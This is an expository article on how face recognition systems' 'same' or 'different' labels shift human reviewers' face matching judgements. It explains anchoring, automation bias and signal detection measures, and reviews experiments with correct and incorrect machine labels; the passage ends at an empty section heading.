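# How Machine Predictions Influence Human Face Matching, Even When They Are Wrong and People Are Warned

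## Face matching by people and by machines

Face matching means deciding whether two images of unfamiliar faces show the same person. Passport officers do it when they compare an applicant with a photograph, and so do bank clerks, shop assistants and police investigators. A face recognition system does it by computing how alike two images are and displaying an answer, usually "same" or "different". In many workplaces a human reviewer then confirms or overturns that answer.

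Reviewers are there to catch the system's mistakes, but they usually see its answer before giving their own. Since 2018, psychologists have run experiments on how this affects their judgement. People's answers shift towards the system's, even when the system is wrong and, in some experiments, even after a warning that it might be. How much this matters depends partly on how well people match faces unaided, and most people are worse at this than they expect.

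### Why unfamiliar faces are hard

People recognise friends and relatives in almost any photograph but have more trouble with strangers. A face looks different from one photograph to the next because of lighting, angle, expression, age, weight and hairstyle, and a viewer who does not know the person cannot tell which of these changes are ordinary for that face. Bindemann and Hole (2020), in *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*, describe an experiment in which participants sorted 40 photographs into piles, one for each person they thought they saw. The photographs showed only two people, 20 of each. Twenty participants who did not know the faces made a median of 7.5 piles, and none made two correct piles. The faces belonged to Dutch celebrities, as *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments*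 explains, and Dutch participants, who knew them, sorted the photographs perfectly or nearly so.

In a later version of the task, the experimenters told participants in advance that the set contained two people, and participants made almost no errors. This outside information changed how they grouped the photographs, even though the photographs were no clearer than before.

More photographs of the same person also help. When participants looked for a target among 30 faces, they found the right one about 50% of the time with a single photograph and about 90% with six, according to Bindemann and Hole. The benefit did not extend to other people's faces, since each face varies in its own way. A passport contains one photograph, so an officer at a counter is near the low end of that range. Some strangers also look alike, so a viewer who allows for large changes in one person's appearance will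 sometimes accept a different person.

Standard face matching tests show participants pairs of faces. Typically half are match pairs (two images of one person) and half are mismatch pairs (images of two different people), so guessing gives 50% correct. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, put the usual error rate at 10 to 20% for good photographs and above 30% for images closer to those in real use. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, give 20 to 30% for standard tests. Much of this variation comes from the choice of images. The average person gets about 81% right on the short form of the original Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose photographs were taken with different cameras but only minutes apart. White, Guilbert and Varela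 (2022), in *GFMT2*, made a harder version by varying head angle, expression and distance from the camera. Average accuracy was 74.5% on this version, in earlier work that *Face matching and metacognition* cites, and 75.4% on the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, the 168 pairs that Carragher and Hancock used in their experiments with machine answers.

Face matching accuracy varies widely between people. *Detecting morphed passport photos* reports a mean of 73% on another test, the Models Face Matching Test, with individual scores from 40% to 97%. Participants who were good at recognising match pairs were no better than others at recognising mismatch pairs (the correlation was −0.18 among 80 people, indistinguishable from zero). Scores also vary with where participants are recruited. Popovic, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Normative face recognition ability test scores vary across online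 participant pools*, found that people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace scored about 10 percentage points lower than university students or users of Prolific, another recruitment site. An experiment on machine answers therefore needs to measure its own unaided baseline rather than use a figure from another group.

People who match faces professionally also make errors. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, ran a test at the Sydney Passport Office in which students walked up to officers' desks with a code number that brought up either their own photograph or one of a similar-looking student. Thirty officers, with ten seconds per photograph, rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. The test was easier than the real job, because the applicants' photographs were only days old and the experimenters had to find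 each "impostor" in a small and varied group of students. On the short Glasgow test, 30 officers averaged 79.2%, statistically no different from the general public's 81.3%. Individual officers ranged from 57% to 95%, and length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests. White and colleagues point out that officers seldom find out whether a decision was right, so they have little to learn from.

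### From two images to a label

A face recognition system first locates the face in each image. A neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers, then converts the face into a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers, called a vector or template. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs of known identity, gradually changing the network's adjustable numbers so that two images of one person produce more similar vectors and images of two people produce less similar ones (Federation of American Scientists, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, 2026). After enough training, the network also works on faces that were not in the training data.

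The system compares the two vectors and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the system declares a match, and the reviewer may see the label "same". If the score is below the threshold, the label is "different". The research system behind Hua and colleagues' labels used a threshold of 0.4. Across their 78 pairs of faces, the match pairs scored between 0.42 and 0.84 and the mismatch pairs between −0.12 and 0.39, so the system sorted every pair correctly. But a pair at 0.42 and a pair at 0.39 are almost equally similar by this measure, yet they get opposite labels, and a reviewer who sees only the labels can't tell that both scores were close to the threshold.

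Showing the score as well does not fully solve this, because scores are easy to misread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these systems, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that a similarity score is not a probability that two images match. Developers also choose their own scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, so a score of 0.9 in one product has no fixed meaning in another.

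Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system labels two different people as the same person, but causes it to miss more true matches. The American Civil Liberties Union once ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's Rekognition system at the default threshold of 80% and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as law enforcement. The errors that the same software makes thus depend on a setting that reviewers usually do not control and may not know.

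With good images, current systems make very few errors. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, as of 30 March 2026, the best performer in NIST's tests missed one match in 500 when comparing two mugshots, with the threshold set so that only one in a million mismatched pairs was accepted as a match. Biometric Update, in *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, reports that an algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350 on photographs from border crossings still missed only 1.08% of matches at the same false match rate. The tests of people used other images, so the error rates cannot be compared exactly, but the average reviewer clearly makes far more errors than these systems.

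Face recognition systems make more errors when the images are poor. In NIST's tests, the system that missed one in 500 matches between mugshots missed about one in 30 when comparing visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk, and surveillance camera footage can be far worse. Error rates also differ between groups, since a system normally applies the same threshold to everybody. For the top performer in March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists gives a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Estimates for such narrow groups are noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

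The one-to-one comparisons so far are examples of verification, in which a system checks a face against one claimed identity. A database search, or identification, compares one face with every face in a collection. This is harder, because each stored face could produce a false match. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, searching 1.6 million mugshots for someone who is not among them would return 1.6 wrong faces on average. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that a search therefore needs a higher threshold than verification to give the same protection against false matches.

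In investigations, the operator may use no threshold. The system then returns a candidate list of the most similar faces in the database, ranked by score, and a person decides whether any of them match. The list always contains somebody, even if the person in the original image was never in the database.

### Where the reviewer sits

An automated passport gate reads the stored photograph from the passport's chip, takes a new photograph of the traveller, and opens if the similarity score for the two is high enough. A border officer simultaneously monitors the gates for errors and the travellers whom the gates reject or cannot process. According to Carragher and Hancock, the European border agency Frontex requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatch pairs and reject fewer than 5% of match pairs. Impostors are rare, so most rejected travellers are probably genuine.

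A reviewer who checks documents works more slowly and often from two photographs. Passport offices, for example, compare the picture in a renewal application with the earlier one and look for people who have applied under two names. Here the system is an aid, and Hua and colleagues stress that the person remains responsible for the final decision. The hardest job is reviewing a candidate list, as police searches generally require. The reviewer must pick one face out of several that resemble the target, or reject them all. In one experiment that Carragher and Hancock cite, both students and passport staff made errors on more than half of the lists.

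In each of these jobs the person acts after the machine and usually knows its output. Researchers have also tried fusion, in which the person and the system judge the pair separately and a formula averages their answers. Fusion can be more accurate than either alone because it combines two independent judgements. A reviewer who has seen the system's label no longer judges independently, so the fusion results don't prove that a human check improves a face recognition system.

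### Anchoring, automation bias and the sensible use of advice

Psychologists studied how earlier information influences judgement long before face recognition was accurate. This influence is usually called anchoring, which *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* (2025), quoting earlier work, defines as "the assimilation of a numeric judgement to a previously considered standard". The classic experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 45% among those who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10.

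A number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates about the United Nations, even though everyone could see that the number was uninformative. Later experiments have found anchoring with words as well as numbers, and in judgements about prices and legal cases as well as general knowledge. *Age similarities in the anchoring effect in emotion intensity judgment* found that even irrelevant anchors shifted people's ratings of emotions, though relevant ones shifted them more. In face matching, an anchored reviewer would examine both faces and still give an answer closer to the label than the faces justify.

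Automation bias, a different failure, means following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. A reviewer with this habit may barely look at the second photograph, or may notice that the ears differ and press "same" anyway. Carragher and Hancock use two related terms from automation research, "misuse" for relying on a machine too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. Disuse deserves as much attention as misuse because a reviewer who overturns the machine's correct answers makes the results worse.

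Neither term fits a reviewer who follows a label for good reason. Unlike the wheel, a modern system's label usually carries a great deal of information. Suppose a reviewer is right on 75% of pairs, a system is right on 97%, and their errors are unrelated. The system will be right and the reviewer wrong on 0.97 × 0.25, or about 24%, of all pairs. The reverse will happen on 0.03 × 0.75, or about 2%. So when they disagree, the system is right about eleven times out of twelve, and a reviewer who knows nothing more about the pair should accept the system's label. If the system were right only half the time, the reviewer would be right in three out of four disagreements and should ignore the label.

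Look-alikes can be hard for both people and machines, so human and machine errors are partly related. A reviewer's certainty also varies from pair to pair, and someone who sees a scar or tattoo on only one of the two faces may have evidence that the system ignored. Carragher and Hancock say that a reviewer should ideally form an independent judgement first, then weigh it against the machine's according to how reliable each has been. They add that human-machine teams rarely achieve this.

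A wrong answer after a wrong label is not enough to show bias, because even an ideal reviewer using an accurate system would sometimes make that mistake. Stronger evidence is that labels still influence people's answers when they carry no information, or influence them just as much when the system's reliability changes. Signs that people look less carefully once a label is on the screen would point to automation bias in particular.

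### Measuring a shift in judgement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. It cannot show whether a label has made people worse at seeing differences or merely readier to answer "same". For that, researchers use signal detection theory, which starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of match pairs that a person calls "same", and the false alarm rate is the share of mismatch pairs that the person calls "same". From these come sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", and the criterion, c:

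d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Sensitivity measures how well a person tells match pairs from mismatch pairs, and is zero for someone who guesses. The criterion measures how much resemblance the person requires before answering "same". It is zero for a person who leans neither way, negative for one who leans towards "same" and positive for one who leans towards "different".

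In many experiments, participants rate how certain they are instead of answering yes or no. Edakoth and colleagues, for example, used a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the faces show different people to "absolutely certain" that they show the same person. They split the scale at each of the six possible points, counted every rating above the split as "same", and computed d′ and c for each split.

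A third measure is precision: of all the pairs that a person calls "same", the share that really are the same person.

Precision = correct "same" answers ÷ all "same" answers

The following rates are invented. A reviewer judges 100 match pairs and 100 mismatch pairs without help, and then a comparable set in which every pair is labeled "same".

| | No label | Label "same" on every pair |
|---|---|---|
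| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.45 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 72% |

Sensitivity barely changes, so this reviewer still tells faces apart about as well as before. The criterion has dropped, so the reviewer now accepts a weaker resemblance as "same". Accuracy falls by only 2.5 points because the extra hits offset most of the extra false alarms, but the number of mismatched pairs the reviewer wrongly accepts rises from 20 to 35.

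Some summaries of this research use the word "precision" where the experiments measured accuracy. The two are equal in the first column of the table only because match and mismatch pairs are equally common and the reviewer has no bias toward either answer. If the same unaided reviewer judged 1,000 pairs of which only 100 were match pairs, as might happen with the results of a database search, they would correctly call 80 of the match pairs "same" and wrongly call 180 of the 900 mismatch pairs "same". Accuracy would still be 80%, but precision would be 80 out of 260, or about 31%.

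## How a machine's label shifts a person's judgement

A label can shift people's answers even when it carries no information about the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave 376 paid volunteers a short face matching test on paper at a biometrics laboratory in Maryland. The test ended with two pairs of famous faces. They excluded 33 volunteers who got these pairs wrong, because these people had probably misunderstood the task or did not know the celebrities, which left 343 for the analysis.

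### The experiment

Apart from the celebrities, each volunteer judged 12 pairs of faces, six matching and six mismatched. The pairs came from the short Glasgow test and from a second collection, which supplied African American faces. Howard and colleagues used similarity scores from a commercial algorithm to choose difficult pairs. Volunteers had no time limit, and most finished within 15 minutes.

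They answered on a seven-point certainty scale, numbered here from −3 (certainly different people) through 0 ("I am not sure") to 3 (certainly the same person). Edakoth and colleagues later used the same scale.

One group of 120 volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on every page, either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one. The experimenters told 103 of them that a computer had made these decisions and 120 that a human had, but they had actually assigned the labels themselves. They printed two versions of the test with opposite labels for each pair, so each label was right half the time across the two versions. Because both versions used the same faces, any consistent difference in the answers to a pair had to come from the label.

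### A change in criterion

Howard and colleagues calculated hit and false alarm rates by counting a rating of 1 or more as "same" and any other rating, including "not sure", as "different". The 223 people who saw labels appear in both right-hand columns below because each saw the label "same" on some pairs and "different" on others.

| | No label (120 people) | Label "same" (223 people) | Label "different" (223 people) |
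|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| False alarm rate | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Volunteers called more pairs "same" when the label read "same", which raised both hits (calling two photos of one person "same") and false alarms (calling photos of two different people "same"). If labels had no effect, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance in about 1 in 100 experiments for hit rates and about 2 in 10,000 for false alarm rates. Accuracy hardly changed, because the extra hits partly offset the extra false alarms.

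The values of d′ and c follow from the two rates. For the label "same", z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67:

d′ = 0.58 − (−0.67) = 1.25

c = −½ [0.58 + (−0.67)] = 0.05

For the label "different", z(0.66) is 0.41 and z(0.17) is −0.95, which gives a d′ of 1.36 and a c of 0.27. These values differ slightly from those in the table because the rates are rounded.

The criterion was 0.22 lower under "same" labels than under "different" labels, so volunteers accepted a weaker resemblance as "same". The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (−0.03 to 0.13 for "same" labels and 0.19 to 0.36 for "different" labels). Without a label, the criterion was halfway between the two, at 0.16, but its interval of 0.07 to 0.26 overlaps both. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between the two labels than for a difference between either label and no label.

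Sensitivity did not measurably change. The intervals for d′ overlap, running from 1.24 to 1.55 without a label, from 1.09 to 1.38 under "same" and from 1.23 to 1.53 under "different". Howard and colleagues also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures discrimination using the whole seven-point scale and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It varied by less than 0.02 between conditions. Still, d′ was lowest under "same" labels, and the intervals are wide enough to allow for a small loss of sensitivity.

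The same laboratory later repeated the test on tablet computers. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found a criterion difference of 0.21 for unmasked faces, almost the same as before. This supports the earlier estimate of the effect's size, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 51 people in this condition, so the replication does not independently establish the effect.

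### How far the answers moved

Howard and colleagues report two effect sizes that seem to disagree. On average, people rated pairs 0.39 points higher when the label was "same" than when it was "different". But they also write that labels shifted judgements by a full step on the scale, so that someone who would have been unsure became "somewhat certain" of a match.

The 0.39 is an average over all answers, many of which probably did not change. If 39 answers in 100 rose by one point and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.39. This figure agrees with the hit and false alarm rates. An answer that rises by one point crosses one of the six places where the scale can be split into "same" and "different", so the average rise is the sum of the increases in the share of answers above each split. At the split between 0 and 1, that share was about 6 percentage points higher for match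 pairs and 8 points higher for mismatch pairs, or 7 on average. If the increase was similar at all six splits, the average rise would be about 0.42, close to the 0.39 that Howard and colleagues measured.

The full step is a shift in the criterion, c. Each split has its own value of c, since a person needs to see more resemblance to answer "absolutely certain" than "somewhat certain". Near the middle of the scale, changing the label from "different" to "same" changed c by about as much as moving the split by one answer. Volunteers thus needed about as much resemblance to answer "somewhat certain this is the same person" under a "same" label as to answer "not sure" under a "different" label. This held only for the two middle splits, and people who were already fairly certain moved by less than a step.

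The labels' influence was not necessarily excessive, because the volunteers could reasonably expect them to be right more than half the time. The experimenters had told them that a computer or a person had already compared the faces, and gave them no feedback that could have shown them the labels were worthless.

Signal detection theory gives the shift that would be ideal for a label of known reliability. If match and mismatch pairs are equally common, and the label's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, then

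difference in c between the two labels = 2 × ln[a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ d′

where a is the probability that a label is right and ln is the natural logarithm. For a label that is right 75% of the time, about as often as the volunteers were, and a d′ of 1.39, the ideal difference is about 1.6. The observed difference of 0.22 would be ideal for a label that is right about 54% of the time. So the volunteers gave these labels more weight than they deserved, but far less than they should give to a good face recognition system.

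### What the shift does to precision

Suppose volunteers judge 500 match pairs and 500 mismatch pairs at the rates in the table. Without labels, they correctly call 350 pairs "same" and wrongly call 95 "same", so precision is 350 out of 445, or 79%. If every pair carries a "same" label, those counts rise to 360 and 125, and precision falls to 74%.

If only 100 of the 1,000 pairs are match pairs, precision is much lower, even without labels. Unaided volunteers find 70 of the match pairs and wrongly accept 171 of the 900 mismatch pairs, so precision is 29%. With a "same" label on every pair, they find 72 match pairs and wrongly accept 225 mismatch pairs, and precision falls to 24%. In this example, the labels lead to two more correct identifications and 54 more false matches.

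These figures measure only the label's influence and do not predict workplace results. An accurate system puts most of its "same" labels on match pairs, and people may change their criterion when they notice matches are rare. The closest real case is perhaps a candidate list from a search without a threshold, because it presents every face as a possible match.

At a passport gate, almost every pair is a match, so "same" labels would barely change precision. If 990 of 1,000 pairs match, precision is about 99.7% with or without the labels. The false alarm rate, the share of impostors the reviewer accepts, is more informative there. In this experiment, it was 19% without labels and 25% with "same" labels.

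### Do labels draw attention away from the faces?

An earlier explanation was that people look at the label instead of the faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) raised this possibility in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* after finding that wrong labels reduced accuracy, particularly among participants who had first seen a long run of correct ones.

Howard and colleagues tested whether labels draw attention away from the faces by measuring sensitivity (d′). Earlier research had found that people discriminate faces better when they attend to them. If labels drew attention away, people should become worse at telling match pairs from mismatch pairs, which would lower d′ and bring the hit rate and false alarm rate closer together. Instead, both rates rose under "same" labels and fell under "different" labels.

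The "different" labels provide the most telling comparison because they were as prominent on the page as the "same" labels, yet d′ was 1.38 with them and 1.39 with no label. In the replication by Barragan and colleagues, d′ for unmasked faces was slightly higher with labels (1.74 for "same" and 1.66 for "different") than in the group without them (1.56). With about 50 people in each group, these differences may well be due to chance, but they don't suggest that labels lowered d′.

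This is good evidence against the idea that labels generally distract people, but it covers only some of the situations in which people use them. The volunteers had unlimited time, so they could read the label and still study both faces. Howard and colleagues contrast forensic examiners, who may spend months on a case, with staff in travel settings, who must decide within seconds. The labels in their experiment were also wrong half the time, whereas Fysh and Bindemann were thinking of people who had learned to rely on labels that were nearly always right. An officer who has watched a system give correct answers for weeks might look less carefully at the next face, and this experiment could not have detected that.

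### Labels from a computer and from a person

Before the test, Howard and colleagues asked each group of volunteers a different question about trust. Of those about to see computer labels, 56% said they trusted a computer to identify a person and 8% said they did not. Of those about to see human labels, 53% said they trusted a human to do so and 18% said they did not. The rest were not sure. The group without labels was asked about their own ability, and more of them expressed trust, with 73% answering "yes" and 9% "no".

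More volunteers distrusted other people than distrusted computers, but the labels had about the same effect whichever source they were attributed to. Changing a label from "different" to "same" raised the false alarm rate by 8.7 percentage points when the label supposedly came from a computer and by 8.3 points when it supposedly came from a person. The hit rate rose by 5.8 and 5.2 points, respectively. *Research volunteers throw humans under the facial recognition bus*, an article in Biometric Update, reported that people are more willing to go along with an algorithm's judgement than with another human's. The volunteers' answers about distrust fit that description, but their decisions showed no such preference.

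The equal effect fits an anchoring account, in which the label's content matters more than its source. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates even though no one trusted it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes advice as a reference point that may bias the decision in this way when it appears together with the faces, as it did here.

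But the result is weak evidence that trust is irrelevant. Nearly equal shares of people trusted the two sources, and only the smaller shares who distrusted them differed. Suppose everyone who distrusted a source ignored its labels, and everyone else followed them equally. The labels would then have influenced 82% of the human-label group and 92% of the computer-label group. If the computer labels raised the false alarm rate by 8.7 points, the human labels would have raised it by about 7.8. An experiment of this size could not reliably detect a difference of one percentage point. No volunteer saw labels from both sources, so the experiment also could not show whether the same person would follow one more than the other.

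### What a criterion shift leaves open

Volunteers accepted less resemblance as a match when a pair was labelled "same", and several processes could explain this. The label might make the two faces look more alike, or it might only make people readier to answer "same". People might also judge most pairs as usual and adopt the label on a few. The measurements are compatible with both descriptions of the effect that Howard and colleagues give. Their introduction calls it a shift in the perception of similarity, and their conclusion places it at "higher levels of decision making".

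The measure c gives the position of a person's cut-off relative to the evidence, so it changes in the same way whether the cut-off or the evidence moves. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on the direction of the tails at its ends. They simulated observers who judged whether lines of 5 and 7 centimetres were "long" or "short". The tails changed the perceived length by 13% in either direction, while the cut-off stayed at 6 centimetres. The effect was therefore purely perceptual, yet c changed and d′ did not. When they moved the cut-off and left perception alone, the values were similar.

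Telling which process is at work requires a different kind of measurement. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023), Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues showed people a line and then asked them either to classify it as shorter or longer than a reference line or to reproduce its length. Participants did not know which task was coming while they looked at the line. The experimenters biased the answers by using the Müller-Lyer illusion, making one kind of line more common, or penalising one kind of error more heavily. All three changed how people classified the lines, but only the illusion clearly changed the lengths they reproduced.

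A face matching label resembles the second of these manipulations because it gives people a reason to expect one answer before they weigh the evidence. It therefore more plausibly changes their decision than how the faces look to them. However, lines are much simpler than faces, and asking people to reproduce what they saw doesn't always measure perception alone. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* found that expectations and rewards also affected people's reproductions of very faint patterns, and that separating perception from decision required computational models.

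The certainty ratings that Howard and colleagues collected cannot show whether the label changed how the faces looked to people or only how they judged them. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* describes two experiments with 204 people in which biases that did not alter perception still affected how confident people said they were. A volunteer who feels more certain that two faces match may therefore see them no differently. Response times have a similar weakness. In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev asked 85 people which of two distributions a number had come from. Changing the odds or the rewards in this task should not alter what anyone sees, but it still produced the patterns in response times and confidence that other researchers had taken as signs of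 altered perception.

Volunteers could also have simply copied the label on a small share of pairs. Suppose they did so on 6% of pairs and otherwise answered like the group without labels, which had a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 19%. Under "same" labels, the hit rate would be 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.70, or 72%, and the false alarm rate would be 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.19, or 24%. The observed rates were 72% and 25%. Under "different" labels, the rates would be 66% and 18%, and the observed rates were 66% and 17%. Copying this often would lower d′ only from 1.40 to about 1.3, a drop well within the uncertainty of the measurements. We therefore can't tell from the hit and false alarm rates alone whether volunteers leaned slightly towards the label on every pair or deferred to it completely on about one pair in 17.

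## Accuracy with a right label, a wrong label and no label

Howard and colleagues' labels were right half the time, so people who leaned towards them gained about as much accuracy from the right labels as they lost from the wrong ones. A working face recognition system is right far more often, so leaning towards its labels should make people more accurate overall. But the reviewer's job is to catch the few wrong labels, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how well they do that.

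### What a fair comparison needs

To measure a label's effect, researchers need to know how people would have answered without it. Fysh and Bindemann found lower accuracy on pairs with wrong labels than on pairs with right ones, but they did not measure how well their participants matched faces unaided. Howard and colleagues tested a separate group without labels. Carragher and Hancock point out that neither experiment imitated a realistic system. Fysh and Bindemann's labels were right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest, and people may rely less on a machine that fails so often.

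Which labels are wrong also matters. In both experiments, the researchers assigned wrong labels without regard to how alike the faces were. A real system mislabels particular pairs, such as two strangers who look alike or two very different photographs of one person, because their similarity scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

Many of the pairs that are hard for a face recognition system are also hard for people. Carragher and Hancock compared the unaided answers of 383 people with similarity scores from a system developed at the University of Surrey. On match pairs, the correlation between human accuracy and similarity was 0.56, so people tended to miss the matches that the system gave low scores. On mismatch pairs it was −0.27, so people tended to be less accurate when the score was higher, though this link was weaker. The overlap is far from complete. Some pairs had scores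 close to the threshold, yet more than 90% of people got them right. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) also reports important differences between the errors of people and those of two automated systems.

Even a partial overlap between the pairs people find hard and the pairs the machine gets wrong can make labels seem to influence people when they don't. Suppose unaided people correctly judge 85% of the pairs the machine gets right and 65% of those it gets wrong. If everyone is then shown the machine's labels and ignores them, accuracy will still be 20 points lower on pairs with wrong labels. Assigning wrong labels at random avoids this problem but is less realistic. The alternative is to use the machine's natural errors and compare answers to the same pairs with and without the label.

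### A system that was right on 82 of 84 pairs

Carragher and Hancock based their five experiments on one design. They recruited adults in the UK through Prolific and divided the 168 pairs of the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test into two equally difficult sets, each with 42 match and 42 mismatch pairs. Everybody judged one set unaided, then the other with the system's answer shown under the question, for example "Computer says: same". A control group saw "offline" instead of an answer. Half the participants began with each set, so every pair appeared both with and without a label, though to different people. Participants had no time limit.

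The experimenters told participants how accurate the system was, reminded them halfway through, and asked them to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. The labels came from the Surrey system, which had classified all 168 pairs correctly. To create wrong labels, Carragher and Hancock reversed its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold, where a slightly worse system would probably have failed first. In Experiment 1a they reversed one match pair and one mismatch pair in each set, which left the labels 97.6% accurate.

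Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5% among the 53 people who saw labels and stayed at about 75% among the 46 controls. Sensitivity rose from 1.67 to 2.34 in the group with labels and hardly changed among the controls. The criterion fell by about the same amount in both groups, so people became more willing to answer "same" as the task went on. Since half the labels read "same" and half "different", any tendency to follow them would largely cancel out in the overall criterion.

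The next table gives the average change in accuracy from the first half to the second, in percentage points. The controls saw no labels, so their column shows how much accuracy on the same pairs changed without labels.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Aided group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, right label | 82 | +14.2 | +2.5 |
| Mismatch, right label | 82 | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Match, wrong label | 2 | −5.0 | +5.2 |
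| Mismatch, wrong label | 2 | −14.8 | −2.6 |

Right labels helped more on match pairs, probably because people initially leaned towards answering "different" and so had more missed matches to correct. They also helped most on the pairs people found hardest, with a correlation of −0.70 between a pair's unaided accuracy and its later gain. Some of that correlation would arise anyway, because pairs with unluckily low accuracy the first time tend to improve the second time, but among the controls it was only −0.36.

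Wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 15 points on mismatch pairs and 5 on match pairs, or by 12 and 10 points relative to the controls. Each figure is an average of only two pairs. Accuracy fell by 19 points on one mismatch pair and 11 on the other, while it fell by 12 on one match pair and rose by 2 on the other. Only about 26 aided people judged each pair in each half, and accuracy on single pairs fluctuated a lot even without labels. Among the controls, it rose by more than 30 points on some pairs and fell by more than 25 on others. The direction of the effect is credible because Carragher and Hancock found it again in a later experiment with 32 altered pairs, but 15 points is a very rough estimate of its size.

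### Errors that a real system made

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used real errors made by Facenet, an openly available face recognition network. They ran it on 200 pairs of male faces, half from a Glasgow database of white faces and half from a database of Arab faces. Facenet could not process two of the pairs and was wrong on 14 of the remaining 198, an accuracy of 92.9%.

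In three online experiments, 94, 78 and 75 people saw Facenet's answers. The experiments varied the accuracy claimed for the system, the share of mismatch pairs and the display of similarity scores. In all three, people did much worse when Facenet was wrong. In the first, performance was 19.3% better with right predictions than with wrong ones. In the second, where half the pairs were match pairs, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth as high with a wrong prediction as with a right one. In the third, performance was 29.2% lower with wrong predictions.

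These gaps combine the harm done by wrong predictions, the help people got from right predictions on the other pairs, and the difficulty of the pairs themselves. Predictions were wrong for only 14 pairs in the first experiment, 9 in the second and 12 in the third, and most of these pairs had scores close to Facenet's threshold. Eleven of Facenet's 14 errors were on Arab faces. In the first experiment 88% of the participants were white, and people generally find it harder to match faces from an ethnic group other than their own. Many of these participants would probably have struggled with the same pairs even if they had seen no label.

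Kokje and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed some pairs to be harder than others. But each pair always came with the same prediction, so the model could not separate the effect of a wrong prediction from the difficulty of the pair. They also note that people did worse with wrong predictions than in a block of the first experiment that had no predictions. Facenet had classified most of the pairs in that block correctly, so this comparison can't separate the two either.

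### The same pairs with and without the wrong label

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) allows a better comparison. The experimenters split the short form of the harder Glasgow test into two sets of 40 pairs and gave it to 160 people in the United States. The Surrey system had made two errors on this test, and the experimenters added two more on pairs close to its threshold, so it was wrong on two pairs in each set. Participants knew it was 95% accurate. They judged one set without labels and the other with them, so across participants the four error pairs appeared in both conditions.

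Without labels, people got an average of 1.55 of the two error pairs right, or about 78%. They scored 82% on the whole set, so these pairs were a little harder than the rest. With the wrong labels on screen, the average fell to about 1.11, or 56%. Difficulty therefore accounts for about 4 points of the gap between 82% and 56%, and the labels for about 22. These results come from only four pairs, but each average is based on 320 answers. The experiment had no control group that did both halves unaided, though Carragher and Hancock's controls had barely changed from one half to the other.

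### Advice that was almost always wrong

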